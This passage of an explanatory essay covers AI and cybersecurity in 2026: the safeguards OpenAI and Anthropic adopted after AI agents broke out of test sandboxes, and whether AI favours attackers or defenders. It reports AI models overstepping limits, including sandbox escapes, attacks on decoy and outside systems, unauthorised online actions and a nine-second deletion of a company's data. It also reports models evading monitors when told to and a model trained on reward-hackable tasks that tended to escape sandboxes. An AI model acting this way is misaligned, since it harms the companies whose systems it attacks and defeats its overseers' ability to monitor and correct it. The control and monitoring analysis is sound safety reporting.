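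Attackers already use open-weight models. The PaperCut campaign used a cheap one, according to *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z.

The developer has to assess the danger of an open-weight model before publishing it, because it can't reverse the decision. Cloud companies can still close the accounts of customers who rent computers for attacks, but that doesn't stop a group with its own hardware. Open-weight models also have defensive uses, and Hugging Face used one to investigate the break-in, so restrictions on publishing them would also hinder defenders.

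OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to soon match its own in ability. If that is right, restricting a hosted model mostly gains time. The value of that time depends on how many flaws defenders fix before similar abilities are freely available.

### Faster patching

A patch works against attackers whichever AI model they use, and also against those who use none. Its weakness is the delay before people install it. If an exploit arrives after one day instead of 20, a company that patches slowly would have to patch about 20 times as fast to compensate.

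Even installing a patch immediately is sometimes too late. Ezra and Zhang describe how details of the two PHP flaws leaked in October, and attackers were trying to exploit them on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before PHP's developers released the fix. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, wrote that AI makes it cheaper to turn a patch into a working exploit, and questioned the common practice of giving staff 7 or 30 days to install patches. Ezra and Zhang write for an investor with a possible interest in security companies, but the 12-hour figure comes from Amazon's own servers.

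Whoever runs the software is responsible for most of the work of securing it. Its maker can help by keeping a flaw secret until the fix is ready and by installing updates automatically. When no fix exists, an organisation needs other barriers, such as a firewall and a network divided into separate parts.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after July 2026

The accidental break-ins exposed weaknesses in isolation, monitoring and instructions, and both companies announced changes in August. OpenAI described many of its changes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

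| Safeguard | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks | Stopped riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks, and outside cyber tests of those models |
| Isolation | Requires stronger sandboxes, and network controls that one compromised service cannot undo | Moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes, and asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation |
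| Least access | Removed vulnerable shared services and cut permanent access rights | Cut the number of accounts with permanent access to sensitive systems, an effort it began in April |
| Live monitoring | Monitors all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools | Blocks a suspected escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Clear scope | Trains models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible | Asks testers to list permitted targets and actions, and to check that each task has a solution |
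| Authority to act | Set clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart | Expects testers to end any run that leaves its scope |

These changes directly address the known failures. Anthropic now wants instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording is a claim about the test, and it was false in the July cases. The check that tasks are solvable would have helped at OpenAI, where some tasks may have been impossible.

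Isolation cannot be the only barrier, because some tests need internet access. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it that access. For such tests, Anthropic will now work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that acts outside its permitted scope.

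The security company Rapid7 argues that a sandbox's boundary includes every service between a capable agent and the internet, as well as the machine the agent runs on. At OpenAI, the agents got out through a shared service of this kind.

After the incidents, Anthropic searched its recent internal tests for escapes. It found no model that had broken out of its sandbox software to reach outside systems. It did find that models had used several faulty configurations, but none of these had led to a break-in elsewhere. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic was checking its own tests, and the July break-ins took place in an outside company's environment.

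### A 30-minute rule and a nine-second deletion

OpenAI's monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The process could therefore take an hour, which would have been quick enough at Hugging Face, where the agents needed several hours to gain administrator-level access across groups of machines, but too slow at PocketOS, where the deletion took nine seconds.

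Ordinary companies therefore depend more on measures that work before anyone notices a problem. Giving an agent a password that opens only one database protects the others. A 48-hour delay, like the one Railway added after the PocketOS deletion, gives a company time to undo a mistaken deletion. The company that deploys the agent has to choose these settings, but its suppliers influence the choice by making some settings easier to use than others.

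OpenAI also monitors what Astra does for its customers and automatically stops actions that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the agent continues. This could prevent accidents like the one at PocketOS, but OpenAI warns that it will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The monitoring also takes a lot of computing. For its internal training and tests, OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

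OpenAI has also tried to make the models themselves less likely to cause accidents. It built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks and placed decoy systems nearby, which the models were not supposed to attack. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

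The improvement is probably real, but a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI also found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, partly because its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to avoid the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI therefore needs other checks besides reading the model's reasoning.

Some of the carelessness happens during training. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that let it earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model before this training and several publicly released Claude models misbehaved less. The experiment used a far higher concentration of such tasks than ordinary training would, but they are not rare. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in the spring,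 it found problems in more than 10% of the sets. Only the developer can remove flawed tasks, and Anthropic admits that its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings.

An incident response plan also needs practice. Before WannaCry, England's health department had a plan for cyberattacks but had not tested it locally. The National Audit Office found that when the worm struck, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. OpenAI's new rules on who can stop a run should help avoid such confusion, but it would be better to test them in a drill, such as a false alarm on a Saturday night, than in a real break-in.

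### Software with fewer flaws

Both exploit_agent's attacks and the break-in at Hugging Face relied on software flaws, so more secure software would have made them harder. But it would not have prevented every accident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

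AI companies now offer tools that repair software flaws as well as find them. Google's CodeMender uses the Gemini model to write fixes automatically. OpenAI's Codex Security looks for flaws, checks that they are real and helps develop patches. OpenAI also runs Patch the Planet with the security firm Trail of Bits to fix open-source software. So far, AI has led to more repairs at browser makers with paid staff than among the volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

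The exploit that Google intercepted in May relied on a logic bug in a login system. Software has a logic bug when it breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, such as when a website shows one customer another customer's bill. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Small teams may therefore not need an elaborate system to start looking for them.

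### 180 million lines of proof

Testing can reveal flaws but can rarely show that none remain. A common method, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Even at a length of 100 bytes, there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs, so no computer can try them all.

Formal verification replaces these trials with a mathematical proof that covers every input. It needs a specification, an exact statement of what the program must or must not do, and a proof that the program meets it. A fairly small program called a proof checker then examines every step of the proof. Formal verification used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has now done it for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem.

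The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The team turned existing fuzzing tests into specifications, and Claude then wrote the proofs. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that the program always exits normally, without crashes or memory errors, for any input under 64 megabytes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

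Nobody has to read all 180 million lines of proof, which would be impossible, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs unusually well suited to language models, since it doesn't matter if the model makes things up along the way.

Through this work, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) ("Anthropic develops a technique for formally verifying existing software with AI"). One was a security flaw in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured files. These fixes may be the more useful result for now, because they can protect anyone who installs them.

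The proofs apply only to the functions that the fuzzing tests reach, in a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V chip. Most office computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for only one complete x86 program.

A proof also guarantees only what its specification states. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point is sound. A program proven never to crash could still show customers each other's bills. Claude also proved that a data-compression component in the Linux kernel follows its published standard, which is a stronger result because it covers what the component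 does, not only whether it crashes. Most programs have no standard that exact, so their developers would have to write one.

### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September that AI favours attackers. As Martin reports his argument, an exploit either works or fails, and this clear signal suits an automated system. Defensive work often has no such signal, and it takes place on live systems. An attacker may lose very little when an attack fails, but a bad patch can cut off a company's staff from its network. A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action, and defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

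Galina Antova, who runs the security start-up Kai, agrees with Chismon that attackers are ahead at the moment. But she told Alspach (2026), in *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months*, that better models would probably give defenders a lasting lead within 12 to 18 months if organisations invest in faster defence. Her company sells autonomous defence, so she has a commercial interest in that forecast.

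Each side has its best evidence at a different stage of the work.

| Stage | For defenders | For attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Software makers can search their own code before release, sometimes with models that attackers cannot get. | An attacker needs only one useful flaw, and a published patch helps to locate it. |
| Fixing flaws | Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two versions of Chrome. | Only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software had a fix. |
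| Installing fixes | Automatic updates can protect many machines without any work by their owners. | The PaperCut attacker breached at least 440 servers within a week of the emergency patches. |

The benefit of finding flaws depends on how many of them developers fix and how many of the fixes are installed. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws in the software on an office computer, developers fix 12% of them, and the computer has half of those 120 fixes a week later. That removes 60 flaws. Another 60 are still open and are easier for attackers to find because their patches are public. If AI then found another 1,000 flaws but developers had no time to fix them, the computer would be no safer, whereas installing the other 60 fixes would double the number of flaws removed.

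Defenders seem strongest at finding flaws and weakest at installing fixes, so Chismon is more convincing about the present. His argument is weaker for repairs that a machine can check, because a proof checker gives defenders the same kind of clear signal that a working exploit gives attackers. Somebody still has to install the verified program without disrupting anything, though.

Data on actual attacks do not settle the dispute. Martin reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is the best evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts. However, Google had already recorded a jump in exploited zero-days in August, and the attacks on PHP and the discovery of exploit_agent came later.

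The balance also varies between victims. Users of a browser that updates itself overnight benefit almost every time AI finds a flaw in it, whereas a hospital that has to test each patch first benefits much later. Chismon suggests that organisations judge each automated defence partly by how much it could affect and whether they could undo its actions. They can safely start with an AI that summarises threat reports, but not with one that changes firewall rules on its own.
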